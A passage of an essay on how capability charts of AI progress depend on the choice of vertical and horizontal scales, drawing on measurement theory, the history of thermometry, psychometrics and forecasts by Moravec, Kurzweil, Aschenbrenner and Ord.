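# Forecasting AI progress from capability charts: what unlabelled axes and undefined measures can and cannot show

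## What a capability chart claims and what its vertical axis must supply

A capability chart plots some measure of what AI systems can do against time, usually placing each model at its release date. Forecasters use such charts to argue that progress is steady, speeding up or about to stall, or that it will cross some threshold in a given year. The horizontal axis causes little trouble because time has standard units. Most of what people conclude from the chart depends on the vertical axis, which is labelled with a word such as "capability", "intelligence" or "autonomy", sometimes with no unit.

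Two well-known charts cover much the same AI models but can lead readers to different forecasts. The research institute Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score per model estimated from many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, publishes the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that a model completes half the time. The ECI rises in a nearly straight line, while the time horizon, plotted on an ordinary linear axis, stays near zero for years and then rises steeply. A reader who has seen only the ECI chart will expect more steady increments, but may expect an explosion if they have seen only the time horizon chart.

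Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, compares the two pictures and asks which is right. He answers that they are essentially the same picture with a different vertical axis, and that neither axis measures capability itself. To judge his answer, we need to know what the numbers on an axis can mean, which psychologists and physicists were debating long before AI models existed.

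### Order, equal steps and a true zero

The usual vocabulary for scales comes from the Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens. In the 1930s, a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science spent seven years debating whether anyone can measure a human sensation such as loudness, and its members disagreed about as much at the end as at the start. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, Stevens (1946) replied that they were disagreeing about the word "measurement", and that there are several kinds of scale. He classified scales by how their numbers can be changed while still serving the scale's purpose.

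Geologists rank minerals by hardness from 1 to 10. Squaring every number would lose no information, because the scale records only which minerals are harder. A scale like this, which gives the order of values but not how far apart they are, is called ordinal. A change to the numbers that preserves their order is called a monotone transformation, and it can stretch or shrink the gaps between them by any amount.

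Celsius is an interval scale, which means that equal steps on it represent equal differences in temperature. Converting to Fahrenheit, by multiplying by 1.8 and adding 32, preserves this property, since the step from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius still equals the step from 20 to 30, but squaring the numbers does not. Calendar dates also form an interval scale. The zero on an interval scale is a convention, so an object at 60 °C is not twice as hot as one at 30 °C, an example given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*. Length, weight and duration are measured on ratio scales, where zero is not a convention. The only change that preserves ratios is a change of unit, such as from inches to centimetres, so an object that is twice as long as another in one unit is twice as long in every unit.

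Different claims about AI progress require different things of the vertical axis. "The new model is better than the old one" requires only that the axis put models in order. "Progress was faster this year than last" compares two differences, so it requires equal intervals, as do "a big leap", "a slowdown" and "hitting a wall". "Ten times better" requires a true zero, as does "exponential" if it means that the quantity itself keeps doubling.

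Stevens classed intelligence scales as ordinal, though he noted that they are meant to approximate interval scales. He did not want to outlaw averages of test scores, which strictly assume equal intervals, because they often prove useful in practice. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, the statisticians Velleman and Wilkinson objected to the revival of Stevens's scale types as a guide for statistical software, arguing that it ignores both the classical criticisms and decades of work in data analysis. That is a fair complaint about rules for which calculations a person may run, and a forecaster can fit a line to any scores. But a chart raises the narrower question of whether a claim such as "progress has sped up" would still be true if the scores were re-expressed in an equally good way.

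### One set of models, three shapes

Suppose five models appear, one a year, and each attempts the same large set of tasks. There are at least three standard measures of a model's performance. The success rate *p* is the share of tasks it completes. The odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), the number of successes per failure. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds.

| Year | Log-odds | Odds | Success rate |
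|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | 0.018 | 2% |
| 2 | −2 | 0.135 | 12% |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 2 | 7.4 | 88% |
| 5 | 4 | 54.6 | 98% |

The log-odds rise by 2 every year, so they form a straight line. The odds multiply by about 7.4 every year, so they grow exponentially. The success rate rises by 10 percentage points in the first year, then by 38, 38 and 10, so it forms an S-curve.

Whether progress slowed in the last year depends on the measure. Compared with the year before, the gain was about a quarter as large in success rate, unchanged in log-odds, and seven times larger in odds. All three calculations are correct, and all three columns rank the models identically because each is a monotone transformation of the others. The ranking therefore gives no reason to prefer one column. Many other scales would also preserve it, since some monotone transformation can turn any rising list of five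 numbers into any other. Someone who knew only the order of the models could draw them on any rising curve without misrepresenting what they knew.

Which column to prefer depends on what the models are for. Out of a thousand tasks, the fourth model fails about 119 and the fifth about 18, so for a system that has to run unattended, the last year's improvement may matter most. For a problem where one success makes up for every failure, the early rise from 18 successes in a thousand to 119 may matter more than any later gain.

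The choice of scale also affects the forecast. Extending the log-odds line by a year gives 6, a success rate of 99.75%, which anyone can check when the sixth model comes out. A straight line fitted to the success rates gives 131%, which is impossible. So the data can show that a scale is a bad choice. But if the log-odds forecast comes true, it confirms only that log-odds on these tasks rise steadily, not that capability does.

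### Growth curves and the logarithmic axis

Four curve shapes often come up in arguments about AI. Here *y* is the measure, *t* is time, and the other letters are positive constants.

| Curve | Formula | Behaviour | On a logarithmic axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | *y* = *a* + *bt* | gains the same amount in every period | rises ever more flatly |
| Exponential | *y* = *a*·e^(*kt*) | grows by the same factor in every period, with doubling time (ln 2)/*k* | a straight line |
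| Logistic | *y* = *L*/(1 + e^(−*k*(*t* − *m*))) | almost exponential at first, steepest at date *m*, then levels off at the ceiling *L* | almost straight, then bends over until it is flat |
| Superexponential | for example *y* = *c*/(*T* − *t*) | the doubling time itself keeps shrinking | bends upward |

In the superexponential example, every doubling takes half as long as the one before, and the curve goes to infinity at date *T*. Some superexponential curves, such as *y* = *a*·e^(*kt*²), stay finite at every date even though their doubling time also keeps shrinking. The early part of a logistic curve looks so much like an exponential that the two are hard to tell apart from data.

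On a logarithmic axis, each equal step multiplies the value by the same factor, so the gridlines might run 1, 10, 100, 1,000. People often plot METR's horizon this way, which makes it look much like the ECI's line. A straight line means the value doubles at regular intervals if the axis is logarithmic, but rises by a constant amount per interval if the axis is ordinary, so a reader who skips the gridlines can mistake one kind of growth for the other.

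An ordinary linear axis can also mislead. If a quantity doubles every six months, it rises more in the latest seven months than in all the time before. Lewis points out that this holds at every date, past and future. Anyone who reads height on such a chart as capability must therefore accept that, whatever the date, capability has grown more in the latest seven months than in all earlier history.

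Stevens allowed logarithms only on ratio scales, because on other scales the shape of the curve can depend on where zero is placed. If a kettle reads 10, 20 and 40 °C at equal intervals of time, the three points lie on a straight line on a logarithmic axis. In Fahrenheit the same readings are 50, 68 and 104, and the line bends upward, so whether the temperature grows "exponentially" depends on the choice of scale. The second rise is still twice the first on both scales. Interval scales like these can therefore support the claim that the increments keep doubling, but not that the kettle is "twice as hot" or that its temperature has a doubling time.

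### From the score to what people care about

METR's horizon does have a proper scale. It is measured in minutes, which have a true zero, so it makes sense to say that the horizon doubled. Lewis accepts this, but he objects when people then treat minutes as a measure of capability.

He splits that reading into two steps. The first goes from the measurement to the thing measured, for instance from a mark on a maths test to the ability to answer questions of that sort, and depends on how reliable the test is. The second goes from that ability to what people care about, being good at maths, and depends on construct validity, the degree to which a measurement captures the thing it is named after.

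If one pupil gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test and another gets 4, the pupil with 6 is probably better at maths. Lewis holds that this conclusion stands even if the steps from mark to ability are only weakly correlated, so long as each correlation is positive. The ranking is fairly robust, but that condition is not quite sufficient. Two weak positive correlations in a row give a positive one overall if the errors at the two steps are unrelated, and they may not be. Coaching for the exact test, for example, can raise marks without much effect on anything else.

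Test marks don't show how much better one pupil is than another. Nobody would say that a pupil with 6 marks out of 10 is "50% better at maths" than a pupil with 4. If the marks are converted to odds, 3:2 and 2:3, the ratio becomes 9:4, and the first pupil is now 125% better on the same two test papers. Nor is it sensible to say that the gap between Alice, who got 3, and the pupil with 4 is half as large as the gap between 4 and 6. Such claims require both links to be close to laws of nature.

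Some abilities can be compared on a single scale. A person who runs 100 metres in 20 seconds is about half as fast as a professional sprinter, because "fast" means little more than speed over a short distance. Most abilities are more like football, which has no single scale. Running speed can be measured on a ratio scale, but a player who runs 10% faster is not a 10% better footballer. For ball control, we don't even have a test whose marks we could trust to be in equal units. The size of the gap between a great player and an ordinary professional also depends on what is measured. Zinedine Zidane did not run ten times faster or kick ten times harder than other professionals, but the best players can be ahead by orders of magnitude in earnings or championships.

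Nancy Cartwright and Rosa Runhardt call concepts that are too many-sided to fit on a single metric without loss of meaning *Ballung* concepts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives poverty and the quality of PhD programmes as examples. "AI capability" looks like another. If it is, we may not even be able to rank models by it. For example, one model may write better code while another reads images better, with no agreed weighting to determine which is more capable overall.

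People can sometimes compare the sizes of gaps as well as rank things in order. Lewis himself points out that the gap in democracy between the United States and North Korea is plainly larger than the gap between Iceland and the United States, though nobody has a unit of democracy. Similarly, few would accept the ECI raised to the 250th power as a natural axis for AI. Such judgements rule out absurd axes, but they don't settle closer cases, such as whether the step from China to Turkey is larger than the step from Turkey to Norway. The choice between a straight line and an exponential may well be one of these closer cases.

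Defenders of the charts can fairly reply that many forecasts make no claim about "capability". A prediction that the time horizon will reach one week by some date is a prediction in hours, and it can be checked. But the forecaster must then explain why a one-week horizon matters, and needs separate evidence to link it to automated jobs or faster research.

### How temperature got its scale

Temperature is an encouraging precedent because it also began as only a ranking. People could sort things from cold to hot long before they could say how much hotter one was than another. In his book *Inventing Temperature*, the historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang reconstructed how that changed, and New York University lecture notes on the book give the episodes and their figures.

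In 1693 Edmond Halley complained that workmen graduated thermometers by private standards, "without any agreement or reference to one another", as quoted in NYU's *Inventing Temperature* notes. The remedy was to fix two points, melting ice and boiling water, and mark equal divisions between them. Thermometers that shared these points still disagreed between them. NYU's notes on the second chapter give figures for three thermometers that all read 0 in ice and 100 in boiling water. When the mercury one reads 50, the alcohol one reads 44 and the water one 26. They agree on which of these baths is hotter but disagree about the size of the gaps, as the three columns do for the five models.

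Chang calls the underlying difficulty the problem of nomic measurement. Temperature can't be observed directly, so we infer it from the expansion of a liquid using some law, but testing that law would require already knowing the temperature. In 1772 Jean-André De Luc tried to solve this by mixing hot and cold water in known proportions and calculating the temperature of the mixture. When the calculated temperature was 40 degrees, the midpoint of his 80-degree scale, the mercury thermometer read 38.6, the alcohol one 33.7 and the water one 19.2, so he chose mercury. But his calculation assumed that the same amount of heat is needed to warm water by each degree, which John Dalton later disputed.

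In the 1840s, Henri Victor Regnault made more progress by requiring only that thermometers of one type agree with each other. Mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass failed this test, differing by more than six degrees when an air thermometer read 350. Two air thermometers filled to different densities stayed within 0.3 degrees of each other up to about 340. The test's great merit was that it needed no theory of heat. It could expose a bad instrument, but it could not prove that the degrees on a good one marked equal steps in temperature.

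That took a theory, and William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, used one to define temperature through an ideal heat engine, without reference to any particular substance. NYU's notes on the fourth chapter of *Inventing Temperature* describe his two definitions. In 1848 he made each degree correspond to the same amount of work from a given quantity of heat. In 1854 he set the ratio of two temperatures equal to the ratio of the heat that a perfectly reversible engine takes in at one and gives out at the other, *T*₁/*T*₂ = *Q*₁/*Q*₂, which gives the scale a true zero. The two scales put temperatures in the same order but space them differently. Air-thermometer readings of 100, 150 and 200 become 100, 141.9 and 180.4 on the 1848 scale, which in modern terms is roughly the logarithm of the later one.

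So even with a sound theory, physicists had to choose between a scale and its logarithm, the same choice that separates the two AI charts. Thomson called the assumption behind the later scale more convenient. That scale agreed with the air thermometer to within half a degree up to 300 °C, and on it an ideal gas expands in proportion to temperature. Later physicists used the scale to correct real gas thermometers, used the corrected thermometers to refine the scale, and repeated the process, which Chang calls epistemic iteration.

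Lewis sees some room for the same thing with AI. Testers can reset a model and repeat an experiment in ways that no human subject would tolerate, and the relation between computing power and a model's prediction error is fairly lawlike. But he is not optimistic, because AI has hardly any fixed points like melting ice, and people design benchmarks to separate the models of the day, so the benchmarks change as the models do. He adds that thermometric liquids differed only by small distortions, whereas AI measures differ in their whole shape. But a water thermometer reads 26 when a mercury one reads 50, which suggests that early thermometry was messier than that. Thermometry eventually acquired a theory that ties the number on the scale to other quantities, which AI does not have.

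### Michell's objection

Psychologists met the same problem with human abilities, and Joel Michell holds that they never solved it. *Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology* (Michell, 1997) separates the scientific task of showing that an attribute is a quantity from the instrumental task of building a procedure that assigns numbers to it. Michell counts an attribute as a quantity if its amounts add, meaning that a larger amount consists of a smaller one plus a difference, and the order of adding makes no difference. One can check this for length by laying rods end to end. The evidence for temperature is indirect, which Michell accepts. He objects that psychologists built instruments without first showing that the attributes were quantities.

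Gustav Fechner, who founded the measurement of sensation in 1860, used the smallest difference a person can notice as his unit and counted upward. Whether such differences add is an empirical question, and Michell describes a test. Suppose a listener judges the step from tone 1 to tone 2 equal to the step from tone 5 to tone 6, and the step from 2 to 3 equal to the step from 6 to 7. If the sensation is a quantity, the listener must also judge the step from 1 to 3 equal to the step from 5 to 7. If the listener judges them unequal, that is evidence against the sensation being a quantity. Fechner thought the matter self-evident and did not test it. Charles Spearman, who proposed a general intelligence behind test scores in 1904, did not test it either.

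This history reflects badly on Stevens, who defined measurement as the assignment of numerals to objects or events according to rules. That definition hardly raises the question of whether the attribute being measured is a quantity. Michell checked 44 psychology books and found a version of Stevens's definition in 39 of them. None gave the definition physicists use, the ratio of a magnitude to a unit. In *Normal Science, Pathological Science and Psychometrics* (2000), Michell made the charge of "pathological science", by which he meant that a discipline had accepted a hypothesis without seriously testing it and then ignored that it had done so.

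Borsboom and Mellenbergh (2004), in *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological*, answered that Michell's charge may be true of older test theory but mostly does not apply to item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty together from right and wrong answers. They argued that psychometricians start from the hypothesis that ability is a quantity and test a model built on it against data, so a good fit supports the hypothesis indirectly. Michell (2004), in *Item Response Models, Pathological Science and the Shape of Error*, replied that he was criticising psychometricians, not their models.

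The defence is persuasive only where a model with different spacing would fit the data worse, and often it would not. For example, one can rewrite any model in log-odds as a model in odds, and the two fit equally well because they predict the same answers. The dispute applies directly to AI because Epoch builds the ECI on a model of this family.

Michell allows for tests that only predict. If marks on a test forecast who will pass a training course, the test is useful whether or not the marks measure any quantity. A capability chart can be useful in the same way if someone has checked that its numbers forecast something. Michell's demand for evidence applies to anyone who goes further and says how fast capability itself is growing.

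## Drawn curves of intelligence and charts of computing power

Some capability charts contain no measurements. The best known are the drawings in Tim Urban's two-part introduction to AI, which he published on his blog Wait But Why in early 2015. Muehlhauser (2015) wrote in *A reply to Wait But Why on machine superintelligence* that the posts were probably among the most-read introductions to the subject since Ray Kurzweil's book a decade earlier.

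In *The AI Revolution*, Urban (2015) draws "intelligence" against time as a curve that barely rises at first and then turns almost straight up. A related picture, which many writers have redrawn, places animals, humans and machines on a single line. The "village idiot" and Einstein are almost side by side, above the animals, and machines are far beyond both.

The steep curve is a hypothesis about how fast AI will improve once it can work on itself. *Superintelligent AI, humanity's final invention* (Kottke, 2015) quotes a passage in which Urban imagines an AI that is as intelligent as the village idiot and has the goal of improving its own intelligence. By the time it reaches Einstein's level, the work has become easier, so it makes bigger leaps, which make still bigger ones possible. Drawing the village idiot next to Einstein reflects another hypothesis, that the whole human range is narrow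 compared with the distance from chimp to human. If so, an AI that reaches the bottom of the human range will soon pass the top.

A drawing is a good way to explain such ideas, especially to a reader who assumed AI would pause at human level. But it can't confirm them, because the artist chose the shape. In the second part of the series, Wait But Why mentions doubters who expect each step in intelligence to be exponentially harder than the last, which would cancel the acceleration. They could draw their own curve, and no data would support either curve over the other. Urban also reports a 2013 survey in which Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked AI experts how soon superintelligence would follow human-level AI. The median answers were a 10% chance within two years and 75% within thirty, so the typical expert thought a near-vertical rise unlikely.

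Adding numbers to the line does not help unless someone has measured them. On the scale in Scott Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ*, a flatworm scores 10, a rat 30, a chimp 60, the village idiot 90, an average person 98 and Einstein 100. Alexander supposes that computers match rats in 2020 and chimps in 2035, a gain of two points a year. At that rate they would match the village idiot in 2050 and Einstein in 2055, which leaves little time to react.

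Those five years come entirely from the spacing. If we keep the numbers up to the village idiot but put the average human at 120 and Einstein at 150, computers that gain two points a year match Einstein in 2080. Both scales put everyone in the same order. Alexander says his spacing is what an evolutionary and neuroscientific perspective would suggest, which is a reason to take it seriously, but nobody has measured the gaps on either scale.

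How narrow the range of human ability is seems to depend on the task, judging by how long AI took to cross it. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, by the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998), reports that chess programs took about forty years to improve from a rating of 800 in 1956 to over 2,700, the level of the world champion, in 1997. Progress was much faster in competition mathematics. Situational Awareness' *From GPT-4 to AGI*, a June 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, describes a test on which a computer science PhD student who didn't much like mathematics scored about 40% and a three-time Olympiad gold medallist scored 90%. The best models scored about 5% in 2021, 50% by mid-2022 and over 90% by the time of the essay. The comparison with chess is loose, since a PhD student is hardly a beginner.

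### One line for animals, people and machines

A more basic objection is that there is no such line. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, point out that intelligence can't grow exponentially unless intelligent beings can at least be put in a single order. They define general intelligence as the ability to use information to reach many kinds of goals in many kinds of surroundings. To turn that into one number, someone has to list the kinds of task, weight them, score a system on each and combine the scores. One model built this way might give a system a score of 3.56, but there will always be another, about as plausible, that gives a very different score.

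Expertium (2025), in *Let's stop making "Intelligence scale" graphs with humans and AI*, makes the same objection with an example. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro could write computer code and speak dozens of languages, but when Expertium asked it for a text of exactly 269 words, it produced 401. Examples like this date quickly, and a commenter replied that OpenAI's o3 model had just done the same task correctly. But the objection doesn't depend on machines being bad at any particular task. Another commenter observed that a chimp would probably beat most people at planning a route through the treetops and judging which branches to avoid, so even animals don't rank below humans in every ability.

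In the same discussion, Steven Byrnes defended the graphs as a teaching aid that, like many diagrams, people can misread. A commenter called sam b accepted that AI abilities are uneven, but expected models to go from worse than humans at almost everything to better at almost everything in less than five years. If so, one line describes the overall change reasonably well.

I think sam b's defence is right about the two ends of the line. If one system beats another at every task, it ranks higher however we weight the tasks, so Model X and Model Y must put the two in the same order. Between the ends, a machine is better than people at some tasks and worse at others, so its rank depends on the weights. That is also where forecasters most want to know how it compares. Even at the ends, the argument shows only which system ranks higher, so it can't support Urban's "170,000 times more intelligent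 than a human", which Muehlhauser quotes, because such a ratio needs a scale with a true zero.

### Brains marked on a price chart

Moravec and Kurzweil avoided undefined units by plotting a measurable quantity, the amount of computation that $1,000 buys. Moravec collected figures for 150 machines from 1900 to 1997 and expressed their speed in millions of instructions per second (MIPS). The points curve upward on a logarithmic axis. Computation per dollar grew about a thousandfold from 1900 to 1940 and a millionfold from 1940 to 1980, and by the late 1990s performance seemed to be doubling every 12 months.

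The data stop there. Moravec then added a mark for the human brain at 100 million MIPS, and predicted that home computers would reach it before 2030. He had an argument for the mark, based on the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye:

1. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so it would take a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS, to match the retina.
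3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so it is worth about 100 million MIPS.

The weak step is the last one, in which Moravec scales from the retina to the brain by volume. He also gives neuron counts of about 100 million for the retina and 100 billion for the brain, a ratio of only 1,000. Scaling by neurons would put the brain at 1 million MIPS, a hundred times lower than his estimate.

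Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second. A general-purpose computer would have needed about 3 million MIPS to do the same, or a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, and counted the near-even match as support for the estimate. But nobody had measured what share of his brainpower Kasparov used. If it were a thousandth, the same match would imply a brain of 3 billion MIPS.

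Moravec had better evidence that hardware matters. By his account, AI programs ran on about 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990, because researchers bought cheaper machines as computing got cheaper, and the field made little progress. From 1990 the computing power available to them doubled every year, and programs began to read text, recognise speech and drive across country. He therefore argues in *Power and Presence* (1998), a book chapter, that the growth of computing power sets the pace at which intelligent machines arrive. This history supports the claim that too little hardware holds AI back, but it doesn't show that enough hardware will produce a mind.

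Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, drew a similar chart from 49 machines but estimated the brain's computing power differently. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. This is 200 times Moravec's figure if we treat an instruction as a calculation. Kurzweil expected 1,000 dollars to buy this much computing power around 2023. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to his 2005 book, he used 10^16 instead.

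Kurzweil argued that such disagreements hardly matter, because even an error of several orders of magnitude (factors of ten) moves the date by relatively few years. The arithmetic is right as long as the trend holds. If computation per dollar doubles every year, an error of a factor of 200 moves the date by less than eight years, but if the doubling time grew to two and a half years, the same error would move it by about 19.

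His chart also changes its unit partway, so the forecast does not simply extend the measured curve. For dates from 2000 onward, he assumed a simpler kind of calculation, suited to imitating neurons, which he reckoned was at least 100 times cheaper than the conventional kind. He estimated that this switch alone was worth about six years.

Grace (2015), writing for the research project AI Impacts, found that hardware prices in 2015 were roughly where Moravec's graph had projected them. In about 2009, hardware equivalent to the brain by his estimate had become cheaper to run than a person paid 100 dollars an hour. She concluded that if he was right about the brain and hardware mattered much more than software, the robot revolution should already have begun. It hadn't, and since the price trend had held up, the error must lie in the graph's brain mark or in the assumption that software would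 keep up. Kurzweil had warned readers about software, calling sufficient hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition".

### Effective compute and the school-age labels

Aschenbrenner's chart covers only a few years, and its vertical axis is meant to account for better software as well. It plots the "effective compute" used to train AI models, on a logarithmic scale. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations a developer spends on making a model. Effective compute multiplies that number by an efficiency factor:

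effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

If a new method reaches the same performance with a tenth of the operations, the efficiency factor rises tenfold. A developer who adopts it and also buys ten times as much hardware has 100 times the effective compute. On a logarithmic axis, each gain adds one order of magnitude.

Aschenbrenner takes his figures for physical compute from Epoch AI, which estimates about 4 × 10^21 operations for GPT-2 in 2019, 3 × 10^23 for GPT-3 in 2020, and between 8 × 10^24 and 4 × 10^25 for GPT-4 in 2023. He adds one to two orders of magnitude for better algorithms and estimates the total rise from GPT-2 to GPT-4 at 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude. He then projects another 3 to 6 by the end of 2027, with a best guess of about 5.

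He labels GPT-2 on this curve as a preschooler, GPT-3 as an elementary schooler and GPT-4 as a smart high schooler, and he places an automated AI researcher near the top. He supports the early labels by comparing what impressed people about each model. GPT-2 could produce a few plausible sentences but barely count to five. GPT-3 could correct grammar and do basic arithmetic, and GPT-4 beat most high schoolers on school and college entrance exams. He calls the comparison "difficult and flawed" but informative.

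He places the top label by reasoning that another rise of the same size should bring another jump of the same size, from a smart high schooler to a PhD or an expert. This works only if equal steps in the logarithm of effective compute produce equal steps in ability, and if the distance from preschooler to high schooler equals the distance from high schooler to researcher. School years can't establish that those distances are equal, because they only put children in order of age. A preschooler becomes a high schooler just by growing up, but few high schoolers become researchers. The exam results support the high-school label for performance on exams, but they don't show where the next label belongs.

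Aschenbrenner's defence is that models have improved reliably with every order of magnitude, and that the people who trusted this trend saw GPT-4 coming. The best evidence for it is scaling laws, formulas that researchers fit to the results of training many models of different sizes. A common form is

*L* = *E* + *A*·*C*^(−*b*)

where *L* is the model's average error in predicting the next piece of text, *C* is training compute, *E* is a floor that no amount of compute can get below, and *A* and *b* are constants fitted to the data. Suppose *b* is 0.05. Each tenfold increase in compute then removes about 11% of whatever error remains above the floor, and halving that error takes about a million times the compute. Situational Awareness puts the range over which the trend has held at more than 15 orders of magnitude of effective compute, which is an impressive regularity.

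But the regularity is in prediction error. Aschenbrenner answers that scores on practical tasks follow similar trends, and that it is "usually just a matter of finding the right log-log graph". If a researcher tries several measures and keeps the one that gives a straight line, the straightness is partly a result of the search. The line is good evidence if the researcher chooses the measure first and the line then predicts the scores of models built later.

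The efficiency factor also introduces some circularity. Researchers calculate it by measuring how much less compute a new method needs to reach a given performance, so a method that raises performance raises effective compute by definition. The finding that models improve with more physical compute is empirical, because it could have turned out false. But when effective compute grows through better algorithms, the claim that this growth improves performance is closer to a restatement of how the unit is defined.

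Aschenbrenner leaves one large category off the chart, which he calls "unhobbling". These are gains that come after the basic training, such as from letting a model write out its reasoning or use tools. He thinks they are about as large as the others but finds them hard to put on the same scale. His examples show why, since the size of the gain depends on what is measured. On mathematics problems, writing out the reasoning can help as much as a more than tenfold increase in compute, while training on human feedback made a small model's answers as popular with human raters as those of a model over 100 times larger.

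### How fast are algorithms improving?

Aschenbrenner's projection uses an efficiency gain of about 3 times, or half an order of magnitude, a year. The best data come from image recognition, where efficiency improved at that rate from 2012 to 2021. Epoch AI found a similar rate for language models up to 2023, with wider error bars. Since then the leading laboratories have largely stopped publishing their methods, so outsiders have had less evidence for estimating the rate.

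Other estimates are much higher. One has a central value of about 6 times a year but a range from 1 to 50, and another ranges from 16 to 60. Because the annual factor compounds, the differences between estimates grow each year. The table shows a three-year projection for each, assuming, as Aschenbrenner does, that physical compute also grows by half an order of magnitude a year.

| Efficiency gain per year | Efficiency gain over three years | Growth in effective compute over three years |
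|---|---|---|
| 1× (no progress) | 1× | 32× |
| 3× | 27× | 850× |
| 6× | 216× | 6,800× |
| 16× | 4,100× | 130,000× |
| 50× | 125,000× | 4 million× |
| 60× | 216,000× | 6.8 million× |

In the top row, the increase over three years is 1.5 orders of magnitude, at most a third of the rise from GPT-2 to GPT-4. In the bottom row it is 6.8, more than that entire rise. A forecaster who trusts the labels could therefore expect the automated researcher within three years or much later, depending on which estimate of efficiency they believe.

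Some of the disagreement is probably about what to count. Situational Awareness cites one set of changes to the design and training of language models that gave a sixfold gain at small scale. It also cites an improved rule for balancing a model's size against its training data, which gave a gain of more than threefold at the scale of GPT-3 and larger gains at larger scales. If a gain grows with the size of the model, there is no single yearly factor, and researchers who compare models of different sizes will get different answers. They will also disagree if only some of them include the gains from unhobbling. Researchers who make projections in effective compute should specify which kind of gain they include, and at what scale.

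### Charts with compute along the bottom

In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, its first reasoning model, with a two-panel chart that plotted the model's accuracy on a mathematics competition against compute rather than time. One panel showed the compute used in training, and the other showed the compute used while answering. Accuracy rose steadily with compute in both panels. The compute axes were logarithmic and had no numbers.

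The philosopher Toby Ord calls this a log-x chart in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025). A logarithmic vertical axis makes exponential progress look merely steady, but a logarithmic horizontal axis makes slowing returns look steady. The straight line has the formula

score = *a* + *b* · log₁₀(compute)

To gain *d* points, a developer must multiply the compute by 10^(*d*/*b*), whatever the starting score. If *b* is 10, each 10-point gain requires ten times as much compute as the previous level. Going from 20% to 50% therefore requires 1,000 times the compute, and going from 50% to 80% requires another 1,000 times.

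Without numbers on the compute axis, a reader can't tell how many times compute multiplies from one tick mark to the next. If accuracy rises 10 points per tick, a gain of 50 points takes 32 times the compute when each tick means a doubling and 100,000 times when each means a factor of ten. The chart looks the same in both cases. So OpenAI's chart was evidence that more compute helped, but readers could not use it to work out how much compute the next improvement would require.

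A straight line on a log-x chart also doesn't show that a method is clever. Ord compares o1's results with those in *Large Language Monkeys*, a 2024 paper that simply ran models on the same problem up to thousands of times and kept the best answer. Its results also looked fairly straight on a log-x chart for scores between about 20% and 80%. Ord guesses that o1 did better than this, since OpenAI took so long to develop it, but says the published data are little evidence either way. He later found the same pattern in data from Epoch AI, where a reasoning model's score on hard mathematics problems rose in a straight line as the number of words and word fragments it produced grew exponentially.

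The results for OpenAI's next model, o3, show how much the horizontal axis can matter. On ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that people find easy, the best score rose from 32% with o1 to 88% with o3 in a few months. But the high-compute version of o3 used over 1,000 times as much compute as the smallest version of o1. Ord put its cost at about $3,000 a puzzle, compared with $3 for an untrained person. The chart did not compare the two models at the same cost, and OpenAI had also trained o3 for this benchmark.

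The usual reply is that prices fall. Ord himself estimated that the cost of a given result was dropping about fourfold a year, a factor of 3 from better algorithms and 1.4 from cheaper hardware. At that rate a thousandfold gap takes five years to close, so he thought the o3 result showed what would be affordable around 2030. A few months later, Ord (2025) noted that the estimated cost of the cheaper version of o3 had risen from $20 to $200 a puzzle. But this was a correction to the estimate, and prices for the same result could still fall.

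The price per puzzle fell much faster than he expected. By July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, had verified a score of 98% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at $0.52 a puzzle. The price had been $3,000 less than two years earlier, so it fell by a factor of more than 5,000, while a fourfold annual decline would have cut it by a factor of about 9. One benchmark can't establish the price of AI in general, especially when developers have trained specifically for it, but on this one the reply was right and the five-year estimate was far too slow.

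Falling prices can also make progress look steady on a chart against time when a chart against compute shows each gain requiring far more compute than the last. Suppose again that each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points, and that the price of compute falls by three quarters every year. A developer with a fixed budget can then buy four times as much compute each year, so its score rises by about 6 points a year, in a straight line. If the price stops falling, the developer has to quadruple its budget every year to keep the same pace.

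High costs may also be worth paying, since the value of an answer need not rise in proportion to the score. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI scaling series*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, suggests that exponential costs probably limit widespread use but might not matter much if a single $100,000 query could solve an open research problem that a $100 query could not.

Ord considers a fall in cost alone to be modest progress, because it shifts the whole curve to the left without changing its slope. He would be more impressed by a steeper curve or one that levels off at a higher score. As an example, he gives a chart by METR researchers that plots performance on machine-learning research tasks against the time allowed. The human curve rises more steeply than those of the AI models of 2024. He asks developers to show each new model at several levels of compute that overlap with those shown for the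 old one, next to results for people and for simple repeated attempts.

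## Benchmark scores over time

A benchmark score measures what a model can do, not how much computing power went into it. The score is usually the percentage of tasks the model completes, and it depends on the tasks, the grading, the number of attempts and the harness, which is the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions during a test.

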